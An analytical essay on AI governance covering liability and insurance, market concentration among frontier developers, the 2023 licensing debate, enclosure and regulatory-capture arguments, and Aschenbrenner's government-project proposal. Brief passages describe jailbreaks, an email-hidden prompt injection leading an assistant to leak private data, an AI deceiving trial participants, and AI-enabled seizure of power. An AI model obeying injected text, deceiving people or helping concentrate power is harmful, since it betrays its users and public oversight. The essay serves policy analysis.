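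Suppose releasing a model now instead of next year earns a company an extra $50 million, but carries a 1 per cent chance of doing $20 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $200 million, four times the gain. A company that never pays for the damage will still release the model now, but if the law makes it pay in full, waiting is the better choice.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues for relying mainly on this kind of liability. (Tort law lets people sue whoever harmed them.) Weil wants strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care. A rule based on reasonable care would only push companies to adopt established safety practices, and no established practices yet make very capable AI safe. A company that expects to pay for harm however careful it was has a reason to look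 for better practices. It also knows its systems better than a regulator does, so it may find cheaper ways to reduce the risk.

Liability stops working when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. If the company in the example has only $2 billion, that is the most it can lose. Its expected loss then falls to $20 million, so releasing the model is profitable again. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

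Compulsory insurance is the usual answer, as with cars. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, so a developer could release a system only if an insurer, or its own investors, agreed to bear the risk. A good insurer charges risky customers more, inspects them and turns some away. But insurance can make customers careless, and insurers competing for business may charge too little. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, therefore proposes a single specialised insurer that covers only catastrophes and is preferably owned jointly by the developers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research.

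Private insurance is also limited. Trout estimates that even the best-insured companies have no more than about $20 billion of cover in total. Alphabet or Microsoft could pay that much without an insurer, so requiring that much cover would mainly affect smaller developers. A $1 trillion catastrophe would cost 50 times as much as the largest private cover would pay.

Weil would address these very large risks by charging companies for near misses. If an AI system running a drug trial deceived 100 people into taking part, and each suffered $100,000 of harm, ordinary damages would come to $10 million. If the court also found that using this system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion, so the court would award each victim another $20 million. The company would then pay for the risk before any catastrophe happened, while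 it still had money and courts still functioned.

American courts generally award such punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award much more than the actual harm, so legislators would probably have to change the law. Someone would also have to estimate the 0.2 per cent. Weil replies that regulators face the same problem earlier, before a failure has revealed anything about the system.

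However, there may be no near misses to give warning before a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has suggested that developers should pay "apocalypse insurance" for this case. It resembles a fee more than an insurance policy, because developers would pay in advance to everyone they put at risk. If a training run had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and people would accept $10 each to bear that risk, the developer would owe the world's roughly 8 billion people $80 billion. A higher risk would cost proportionately more.

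Soares argues that even a strict believer in free markets should object to what AI companies do now, because if taking someone's property without payment is theft, then so is risking their life without payment. Soares does not expect any country to adopt the scheme and favours a worldwide halt enforced by governments. Trout suggests a similar but more practical scheme, in which the government acts as insurer of last resort and charges premiums that reflect each company's risk, which would in effect tax danger.

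Liability leaves other gaps, which Weil sets out in *The limits of liability* (2024). Safety research benefits every developer, including those that did not pay for it, so companies will do too little of it even if they must pay for all the harm they cause. Courts can also do little about the race itself. If one company publishes details that help a rival catch up, and a third company then rushes to release an unsafe model, nobody could plausibly sue the first. Foreign developers may have no assets within a court's reach.

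Liability would also lose much of its force if the state took over the leading AI companies. Governments often have legal immunity, and their officials respond more to political pressure than to the threat of damages.

All these schemes keep AI companies private and let them decide what to build, but they still depend on the state to write the rules, run the courts and make companies buy insurance. They are weakest at dealing with catastrophes. A court can measure the damage from an ordinary accident afterwards, but the price put on the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened depends on someone's guess.

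### Why one company might be cheapest

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Water supply is a standard example, since a second company would have to dig up the same streets to lay its own pipes. Companies in such markets usually pay a large fixed cost to enter, then very little for each additional customer.

AI models have costs of this kind. Suppose, for illustration, that training a model costs $1 billion, running it costs $2 per unit of output, and customers want a billion units. One company can supply them all for $3 billion, or $3 a unit. If two companies each train a model and split the market equally, the total is $4 billion, or $4 a unit. With five companies it is $7 billion, or $7 a unit, and $4 billion of that is spent training four additional models that do much the same thing as the first.

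Price competition makes matters worse for the companies. If customers think two models are equally good, each company can win business by charging slightly less than the other, until the price approaches the $2 running cost. At that price, neither earns back the $1 billion it spent on training. Eventually one gives up or sells itself to the other, and the survivor can raise its price.

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra found this cost structure in the market for large AI models. They cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier training had roughly tripled each year for 15 years. As training gets more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer companies. Suppose customers pay a total of $10 billion a year above running costs, and training costs each company $1 billion a year. The market can support ten companies. If training rises to $9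 billion and the total margin only doubles to $20 billion, the market can support two. If the margin also rises ninefold, all ten can survive. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether training costs or expected profits would grow faster.

They also compared AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s, where years of heavy losses ended with one or a few dominant companies. Social networks tend strongly towards monopoly because people join the network their friends use. This effect is much weaker for chatbots, since one user gains little when another signs up. User data helps improve models, but it was not the main source of progress. Habit does protect the market leader, because many people keep using the first service they tried.

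Suppliers can also create a monopoly. Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition between models but almost none in the chips that run them. By one estimate from early 2024, Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main chips for AI. Large technology companies that rent out computing power had also bought stakes in AI developers. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and its exclusive cloud provider, which gave it considerable power over a company it was also starting to compete with.

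### The market in 2026

The market became more competitive while Korinek and Vipra were writing. At the time of their first draft, in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, and users comparing answers preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only 58 per cent of the time. Musk's company xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding.

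The leading firms have remained close. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points represented about four months of progress. Eight days after the release, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

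The cost of a given level of performance has also fallen rapidly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two years. Better chips and methods would lower costs even under a monopoly, so the fall does not prove that competition is working. But a secure monopolist could keep most of the savings, whereas customers can now switch to a similar model from another company.

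The number of companies at the very top is still small. Five American developers (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord, along with Nvidia. Only Anthropic and OpenAI hold the highest scores on Epoch AI's index. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* describes lively competition in large AI models but lasting concentration in hardware and data. Two or three strong competitors can keep prices down, but one merger or bankruptcy would change such a market greatly. Close competition may also not last if, as in the worked example, the companies fail to earn back what they spend on training.

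### How copying limits a monopoly

Anyone with suitable machines can sell access to an open-weight model, so the price falls towards the cost of running it. The model's developer lacks the protection that a water company gets from owning pipes its competitors cannot copy. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the closed ones, so a company that raised its prices sharply would lose customers who could make do with slightly older technology.

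Ideas also spread, even when the weights stay secret. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so researchers can take what they know to another company. A published result, or just the news that a method works, saves rivals from paying for failed experiments. Companies have become more secretive since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but the narrow gaps of 2026 suggest that secrecy has not delayed their rivals much.

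A developer that can charge a high price for only three months may decide not to pay for training at all, which is the usual argument for patents and copyright. Some companies have other reasons to pay for training. Korinek and Vipra note that Meta could give its Llama models away because it earned its money from advertising, and that it had entered the market late and needed a way to attract users. A supply of free models that depends on a few large companies' strategies could stop if those strategies changed.

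Short leads also weaken the incentive to race. The prize in the race models is largely the monopoly that the winner expects, and companies have less reason to take risks for a few months of extra sales. In Gan's example, halving the effect of an early arrival on a company's chance of winning the prize cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. The evidence from 2026 against a lasting monopoly is therefore also evidence against the winner-takes-all assumption in the 2013 model. But companies may still race if they believe that a future lead will be permanent.

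### How AI that improves AI could restore it

Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a company uses its best model to help build the next one. Better AI speeds up the company's research, which leads to still better AI. If further progress does not become too difficult, the company's lead over its competitors can keep growing.

Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another, and research speeds up tenfold once AI can do most of it. In the three months before its rival reaches that point, the leader does work that would once have taken 30 months. Customers choosing between two models, or governments comparing two weapons, would then see a gap in ability ten times as large as before, even though the rival is still only three months behind and will speed up too.

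Copying would help less in these conditions. An open-weight model three months old could be far worse than the latest one, and the leader could keep its newest model for its own research instead of selling access to it. Computing power, which nobody can copy, would also matter more because extra chips would do the work of extra researchers. Korinek and Vipra suggest making companies share research results and give outsiders prompt access to their best tools, although they recognise that this could spread dangerous capabilities.

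The near tie between Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that the feedback loop had not yet separated the leading companies by November 2026. But the comparison covers only models that the public could use, so a developer that had begun to pull ahead could look much like its competitors until it released its newer models.

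## The licensing proposals of 2023 and the enclosure argument against them

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress to create an agency that would license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Supporters hoped licensing would keep competing companies from releasing dangerous systems. Opponents thought it would hand the technology to the companies asking for licensing.

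### What *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the detailed case for government oversight in *Frontier AI Regulation* that July. The 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. One of the academics, Anton Korinek, also wrote about monopoly in AI. Not every author endorsed every claim.

Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. They did not think the models of 2023 had reached this level, but thought the next generation might. They gave three reasons why ordinary regulation would struggle with such models.

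Developers cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Researchers dispute how often this happens. Users also find abilities that the developer missed, such as models' ability to solve harder problems when told to reason step by step.

Misuse is hard to prevent after release. Users keep finding "jailbreaks", which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, so that an AI assistant reading it sends the attacker private data. Developers often cannot tell good uses from bad ones, because writing a company newsletter takes much the same skill as writing a propaganda leaflet.

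Models also spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Rivals can catch up without copying. DeepMind had a model better than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

Together, these problems weaken any law that only punishes harm afterwards. A company might release a model without knowing it is dangerous, and by the time anyone finds out, criminals and hostile governments might have copies. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted experts, companies and civil society to write safety standards. They also wanted regulators to get information through mandatory reports, audits and whistleblower protections. Developers would assess each model's risks, let outside experts test it, and monitor it after release.

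The assessed risk would determine how a company could release a model. A chatbot that answers school biology questions would face no special limits. An assistant that helps design vaccines, but could also predict which viruses would evade them, would need strong safeguards. A company would have to withhold, and should consider deleting, a model that could design a pandemic virus and order its manufacture.

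Governments could enforce the standards through voluntary certificates, fines or licences. A licence to release a model would work like the approval of a new medicine. A licence to develop one would be required before training, because thieves might steal a model before its release and companies use unreleased models internally. A developer might have to show good security and a completed risk assessment to get this licence. American law already has similar rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold dangerous germs.

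Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious about licensing than their critics sometimes suggest. They thought it was justified only for the most dangerous activities, where other rules seemed inadequate, and might be excessive for the models of 2023. They also warned that licences could centralise power, that governments could abuse them, and that companies could capture the regulator. The precautions they suggested included subsidies for small developers and a waiting period before former officials could work for the companies they had regulated.

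### Howard's reply

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, answered a few days later. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) began as a critical review of a draft that Anderljung and a colleague had given him. Yonadav Shavit, who also co-wrote the paper Howard was reviewing, helped him strengthen the criticism.

Howard starts from the fact that these models are general-purpose tools. Nobody can build one that is incapable of harm, any more than they can build a computer that can't write a blackmail letter. A government that insists on a guarantee of safety must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot.

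People who have the full model can do much more than people who only use the service. They can retrain it, study its inner workings, remove its limits and use it to build a better one. Howard argues that if AI became the most powerful technology in history, anyone who wanted power would need full access, and the rich and the unscrupulous would get it. Large companies and governments could pay to train a model, at about $100 million by the estimates of the time. Others could use theft, bribery or blackmail, or seek jobs in the AI companies and the agencies that oversee them.

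Howard points out that the graphics chips in gaming machines can also train AI, and that volunteers have pooled their home computers for large scientific projects. An effective ban on unlicensed training would therefore require surveillance of private machines. It would likely divide society between those with full access to AI and everyone else. Howard thinks history shows that such large gaps in power lead to subjection or violence and are very hard to reverse. In his title, he compares this division to the centuries before the Enlightenment, when most societies restricted education and political power to an elite.

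Howard would regulate the use of AI models but not their development. People who misuse a model would be held responsible for the harm, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and sometimes pass a safety check. Governments would protect dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA. Open models would let security experts and biologists everywhere look for threats.

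Howard's main argument against licensing applies only if AI becomes enormously powerful, whereas many opponents of AI regulation rest their case on AI being harmless. If progress stalls, he thinks licensing would needlessly protect existing companies to some extent, but society could live with that. Howard also says that "we have time", citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1 per cent. That claim has held up poorly, since within three years the US government was restricting a commercial model because of its capabilities.

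Howard says that Anderljung and colleagues failed to address the gap in power between those with full access and those without. They do warn in their published paper that licensing could centralise power, but they write only a few sentences on how to prevent this.

Howard's reply has a weakness, because it claims both that control is futile and that it would concentrate power catastrophically. If anyone can get a leaked copy of a model, the gap in power closes. Both claims can hold only if control keeps models from most people but not from criminals and spies. That could happen if, for example, stealing a model took the resources of an intelligence service, but it is a much narrower prediction than either claim alone.

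### The enclosure argument in five steps

Howard writes about centralisation and never uses the word "enclosure". CircleID's *The AI Enclosure Movement* does use it for attempts to shut out open-source AI, but the justification it disputes is that open models help China, and safety hardly comes into it. The enclosure argument combines Howard's reasoning about power with the older idea of fencing off a shared resource:

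1. AI capability rests on shared knowledge, and people can share it without using it up.
2. Restricting AI for the sake of safety leaves full access to a few.
3. Those few gain power that outsiders cannot check or undo.
4. This danger is greater than the danger of wide access.
5. Therefore, safety does not justify the restriction.

The first half of this premise, about shared knowledge, is well supported. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) observes that current models would not exist without online forums, encyclopedias, open-source code and other freely available work. Knowledge of how to build models is also widespread. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, give the example of Falcon, then one of the best open models. Its developers trained it on 384 processors for 60 days, which would have cost roughly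 $800,000 at the lowest rental price.

The second half of the premise is true of model weights but not of the computing power needed to run them. Even where the premise holds, it shows only that restriction has a downside. Instructions for making a deadly virus also rest on shared science, and anyone can copy them without loss, but that is no reason to publish them.

**Full access for a few.** If full access means holding the weights, most people already lack it for the best models because OpenAI and Anthropic choose to keep their weights private. Licensing would also rule out publishing weights, since a developer that publishes them cannot promise to monitor every user or withdraw a faulty version.

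Companies can also give different customers different versions of a service. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Anthropic's Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, uses the same base model as the company's restricted Mythos. Fable passes questions on hacking, biology and other risky subjects to an older model, so organisations with access to Mythos have abilities that the public does not.

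But a restriction in one country does not bind developers elsewhere. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) begins with the Chinese company Moonshot's release of its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones, so American rules alone would delay wide access more than prevent it. The premise holds only if nearly every capable country enforces the restrictions, or if a few months' lead matters a great deal at the time.

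Howard fears that companies in control of the best models could gain power that nobody can check or undo, shaping what people believe and censoring what they read. But licensed companies would still be subject to courts and taxes and have to compete with each other, and a government could withdraw a licence. Howard replies that the licensing board might then become the most powerful group in the world. This is a fair objection to treating the state as a neutral guardian, and Anderljung and colleagues concede that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse such powers.

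The claim that nobody could undo the damage from restriction is weaker. Congress loosened the government's atomic monopoly after eight years, and Washington eventually dropped most of its controls on encryption. Nobody can recall model weights after release, so on this point caution favours restriction. The exception is the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe. If it gave one company a growing lead, repealing the law might come too late to help anyone else, so the claim depends on whether such a loop takes hold.

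The enclosure argument depends most on its fourth premise, about which danger is greater. Someone could accept the first three and still favour restriction because they believe a few overpowerful companies are less dangerous than a weapon anyone can download.

Howard defends the premise by arguing that most people are not criminals and would use powerful models to create and protect. Computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026) makes a similar argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, pointing out that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. This works well when a mistake does limited damage and can be repaired quickly, but less well against a new virus, which one person could release and which might spread for months before anyone had a vaccine.

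Whether restricting a powerful model is safer than releasing it depends on how good defences are and how likely the model's holders are to abuse it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10 million people download the model and one in a million of them, or ten people, attempts a catastrophic attack. If defences stop 99 per cent of such attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent. If they stop only half, it is 99.9 per cent. Suppose instead that only five organisations hold the model, and each has a 2 per cent chance of using it to seize lasting power. The chance that at least one does so is also about 10 per cent. Restriction is then about as dangerous as release if defences are good, and far safer if they are poor. But if each organisation's chance of seizing power were 20 per cent, the risk under restriction would be 67 per cent.

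Nobody has reliable figures for any of these quantities. Howard offers none, and Anderljung and colleagues list the balance between attack and defence among their main uncertainties. More powerful AI would increase both the harm the few could do to everyone else and the harm a single attacker could do with a downloaded copy, so it does not settle the comparison either.

Even if concentrated power is the greater danger, the enclosure argument's conclusion goes too far, because restrictions vary in severity. Computer security researchers often keep a newly found flaw secret until the manufacturer can repair it. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a similar delay for dangerous open-weight models, "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible". Howard objects that this condition would never be met, since anyone can retrain an open model for any purpose. But a government could set a time limit,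 and a six-month delay would give its beneficiaries much less power than a permanent ban would.

The premises better support placing the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a restriction, requiring them to show that it would prevent more harm than it causes by concentrating power. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* takes roughly this position. It would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Both dangers are so uncertain that whoever bears the burden of proof will often fail to meet it.

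### When training itself is the enclosure

Other writers use "enclosure" for something AI companies have already done. They argue that the companies took a common culture, built up by millions of people, and turned it into private products. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) makes this argument about scientific literature. It cites research finding that training material would be the largest cost of a major model if developers had to pay for the work of producing that material. AI companies hope for trillions of dollars in revenue, while the people whose work they used have received only low billions, mostly from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors.

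Williams admits that the comparison with land is imperfect, because a scientific article is still there after a company has trained a model on it. Williams thinks the greater damage is to the communities that produce shared knowledge. Volunteers and reviewers now must sort through many poor AI-written contributions. Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with the help of language models because so many were unacceptable.

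In *The Third Enclosure Movement*, Katyal, Morten and Dean describe how AI companies protect their algorithms and training data as trade secrets, while websites increasingly use paywalls and other barriers to keep the companies out. These barriers also block researchers and the public from material that was once open.

The two uses of the word lead to different remedies. If safety rules are the enclosure, the remedy is to let people publish weights and to refuse licensing. If training is the enclosure, publishing the weights is at best a partial remedy. The public gets the finished model, but the people who wrote the training material still have no payment and no say, and free models may make the flood of poor contributions worse. Writers who see training as the enclosure therefore want the public to have more power over the companies:

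- *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposes a public trust for training data, so that people can decide collectively how AI developers use it.
- Timcke, in *The Enclosure of the Mind*, points towards democratic control of the data centres and other infrastructure behind AI.
- Katyal and colleagues would make companies disclose more about their models and data, and extend the copyright exception for fair use to trade secrets.

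Senator Sanders's proposed public fund rests on a similar claim about collective knowledge.

Some of these remedies would work against each other. If every developer had to pay for its training data, Anthropic could afford this more easily than a university or a volunteer group, so compensating authors could leave even fewer companies able to build models. Katyal and colleagues share this worry and expect a tangle of licensing agreements to obstruct research. Exempting open-weight developers from payment would help them compete, but authors would still be working for them unpaid.

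### The charge of regulatory capture

The enclosure argument does not depend on anyone's motives, since a licence proposed in good faith could concentrate power just as effectively as one proposed out of self-interest. Many critics also charge that AI companies talk about danger to get rules that protect them from competitors.

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. Wernick, in *Coase, Property Rights, and the AI Debate Everyone Is Having Backwards*, quotes Stigler's thesis that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Companies want the state's help because only the state can forbid others to compete, and politicians want votes and money in return. Suppose a rule that keeps out newcomers is worth $300 million a year to each of three companies and costs each of 200 million customers $6 a year. The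 customers lose $1.2 billion in total, which is more than the $900 million the companies gain, but each company has good reason to spend millions lobbying for the rule, and no customer has enough at stake to spend a week fighting it.

Wernick concludes that no AI safety regulation can escape capture, whereas Stigler claimed only that regulation is captured "as a rule". Wernick would instead give people property rights in their personal data and let courts settle disputes over harm. But legislators would have to define those rights, and companies could lobby them over the definitions too.

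In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen described AI politics with a phrase from the economist Bruce Yandle, "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported American bans on alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited by selling it illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are company heads who would make more money if regulation shut out start-ups and open-source developers. The phrase is useful for describing a rule that has honest supporters but mainly benefits the dishonest ones.

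Andreessen later said that Biden administration officials had described such a plan to him at meetings in spring 2024. *What Dario Wanted*, a blog post that pastormiles wrote with the help of AI, collects quotations from Andreessen's interviews. By his account, the officials told him not to fund AI start-ups, because the field would consist of "two or three big companies working closely with the government". When he objected that universities everywhere teach the mathematics behind AI, they reportedly replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same again.

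If accurate, this would be strong evidence that some officials wanted the outcome Howard feared. But it is one participant's recollection, and Andreessen runs a firm that invests in AI start-ups. Whatever officials said in private, the administration's main public measure, the 2023 executive order, required large developers to report to the government but not to seek its permission.

Kapoor and Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists with less at stake financially, doubted in June 2023 that licensing could work for long, because training keeps getting cheaper. The cost of training an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. At that pace, a $100 million training run would cost about $11.5 million four years later, and there would eventually be too many capable developers to police. They thought licensing the most powerful models might gain a few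 years, but only if every capable developer complied or governments took on extraordinary powers.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that having only a few models would create dangers. A flaw in one model could make thousands of apps built on it vulnerable. If every employer used the same model to screen applicants, a person rejected by one employer might be rejected by all of them. A small group of companies would also decide what chatbots may say and could influence the opinions of everyone who talks to them. They regarded the lobbying for licences as a form of regulatory capture already under way.

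In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Fortune (2025) reported that the quarrel spread through Silicon Valley and that another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, criticised the AI safety movement more widely. In June 2026 Sacks said that Anthropic regarded competition as a dangerous race and therefore wanted to "create a cartel". As evidence, he pointed out that several of the Biden administration's AI officials had joined the company.

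By August, Sacks had left the White House post and was warning against "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China faced no such delay. The evidence about former officials is relevant because people who expect a job in an industry may treat it leniently, but it is equally consistent with a safety-minded company hiring people who already shared its views.

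Sacks and his fellow podcast hosts prefer self-regulation. They want a coalition of developers to set testing standards, much as the video game industry rates its own games, according to Shortform's *World's First Trillionaire, Anthropic Fable Banned, The New Oligarchs, Iran Peace Deal* (2026), a summary of their June 2026 episode. Stigler's theory gives no reason to trust this arrangement more than licensing, because the largest companies would probably lead the coalition and its standards could also keep out newcomers.

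### Replies to the charge

Defenders of regulation answer that rules can exempt small companies. Jeremy Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made this argument in August 2026. Amodei was answering the investor Gavin Baker, who had criticised Anthropic on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, and others apply only to the most advanced models.

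The size of the company matters because many compliance costs are fixed. Suppose testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year. Anthropic's annual revenue was running at about $65 billion in August 2026, so it would pay 0.03 per cent of revenue, but a start-up with revenue of $10 million would owe twice its revenue. Exempting small companies removes that burden. A would-be cartel would also have little reason to request a rule that imposes costs only on the largest companies, because the rule helps the competitors it would want to exclude.

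Exemptions offer less protection to a small company that wants to build a frontier model. If the threshold depended on the model rather than on revenue, the company would lose its exemption just as it began to threaten the leaders. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, perhaps more than any developer had used at the time. If such a figure stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, smaller developers will eventually cross it.

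Size exemptions do not help open-weight developers meet a requirement to monitor users or withdraw a model. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open weights while addressing their particular risks, but whether the rules leave that room depends on what they require. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore weakest against disclosure rules for large companies and strongest against licences whose conditions only a closed model can meet.

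Jeremy Kahn replies that regulated industries often remain competitive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and he does not think regulation is the main reason for concentration among car makers. The restaurant comparison is not very reassuring, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model and an inspector can judge a kitchen by well-known standards.

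Medicines are a closer comparison, but Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, find that drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly in several respects. A regulator would struggle to define the product it was approving and would face risks of unknown probability. Vague standards leave more to officials' judgment, which companies with experts and lobbyists are well placed to influence.

Finally, a company's motive for mentioning a risk is weak evidence about whether the risk is real. A maker of fire doors profits from strict building codes, but fires are still dangerous. *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, a rebuttal of Sacks and his co-hosts, notes that they repeatedly agreed that AI poses an existential risk. Someone who accepts the risk can still think Anthropic's proposals are self-serving, but then has to propose another way to address it.

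Motives affect how much weight either side's claims deserve, since Anthropic could gain from licensing and Andreessen's investments could benefit without it. Evidence from people with no stake should count for more. Anthropic gave up military work in 2026 because the Pentagon would not accept its limits on use, which is hard to explain if the company cares only about money.

The theory of regulatory capture is more useful for designing rules than for judging whether AI is dangerous. According to the blogger pastormiles, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are writing a scale for how serious a jailbreak must be before a model is withdrawn. They know the systems well, but they have an interest in where the threshold is set. Anderljung and colleagues had recommended including a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking and relying on independent experts, so that the regulated companies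 would not be the only participants who understood the technology.

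## The proposal for a government AI project, 2024 and 2025

The licensing proposals of 2023 would have left frontier models with the companies that built them. A year later, some writers argued that no company could safely hold such models and that the US government would have to take charge of building them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in his long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Most later proposals either tried to design the project he predicted or looked for a way to avoid it.

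### Aschenbrenner's argument from theft

Aschenbrenner expected that around 2027 AI companies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. He thought that once AI did most AI research, a decade's progress might take a year. This "intelligence explosion" would lead to superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that superintelligence would probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s and that a lead of a few months could decide a war.

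A rival that stole a model's weights, however, would benefit from everything its developer had spent. In another chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner distinguishes between stealing weights and stealing "algorithmic secrets", the methods that make training work better. Stolen weights matter most once a model can do AI research, because a country that was far behind could then start its own intelligence explosion. The methods would matter sooner. Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods made training about three times as efficient each year, so two years of secrets would be worth ten times as many chips, and four years a hundred times as many. By comparison, American limits on chip exports had raised Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold.

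Companies have too little reason to prevent such thefts. A company falls behind its competitors if strict security slows its research by 10 per cent, although the United States would be better off if every company accepted the delay. Companies therefore neglect security for the same reason that firms in the race models neglect safety.

Aschenbrenner thought that only the government could provide the necessary security. He wanted data centres with no outside connection and the physical protection of a military base. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave their jobs. Unlike a company, the government can also imprison people who leak secrets. His key estimate comes from a security expert he does not name, who thought that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably still steal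 the weights if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought that only something like a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 per cent.

One anonymous estimate is weak support for such a large conclusion. Aschenbrenner admits that the government's own record is imperfect, and his examples of successful spying include the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government.

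### China, the chain of command and the form of the project

Aschenbrenner argued that theft would also make accidents more likely. With a lead of one or two years, the United States could delay a training run whose safety tests looked doubtful, but if theft cut that lead to one or two months, it would have to press on or risk letting China get there first. He thought ordinary regulation would be too slow when the situation might change every week.

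He also did not trust company heads with what he regarded as a weapon. He thought a chief executive who controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government without the help of the company's staff, because AI would have replaced most of them. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military. The arrangements AI companies made to restrain themselves, he wrote, "collapsed the first time they were tested". OpenAI's nonprofit board had dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days.

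Aschenbrenner thought the project could proceed without government ownership. The companies might become contractors like Boeing, or "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with the government and the large cloud providers. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars. The Manhattan Project had been hidden even from the vice president, so Aschenbrenner suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's leaders. Allies would share the work, and other countries would receive peaceful benefits if they gave up building superintelligence themselves. Companies could develop civilian uses once the danger had passed, as Boeing built airliners with technology from its military bombers.

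Aschenbrenner described the government project mainly as a forecast. Governments had ignored Covid until the last moment and then shut down whole countries within weeks, and he expected frightening demonstrations of AI to make them act just as suddenly. He also argued that the project would be the only sane choice. That is a separate claim, because a government could take over and do the job badly, and he acknowledged that he could not be sure it would be competent.

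Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts against events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technical forecasts had come true or were on course. The political ones had mostly failed so far, since the companies had not merged and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars. Aschenbrenner expected the government project to begin between late 2026 and 2028, so the deadline for that forecast has not passed.

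### Deterrence instead of a project

In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, proposed an alternative in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could upset the balance of power, but thought this was a reason not to start a government project to build it.

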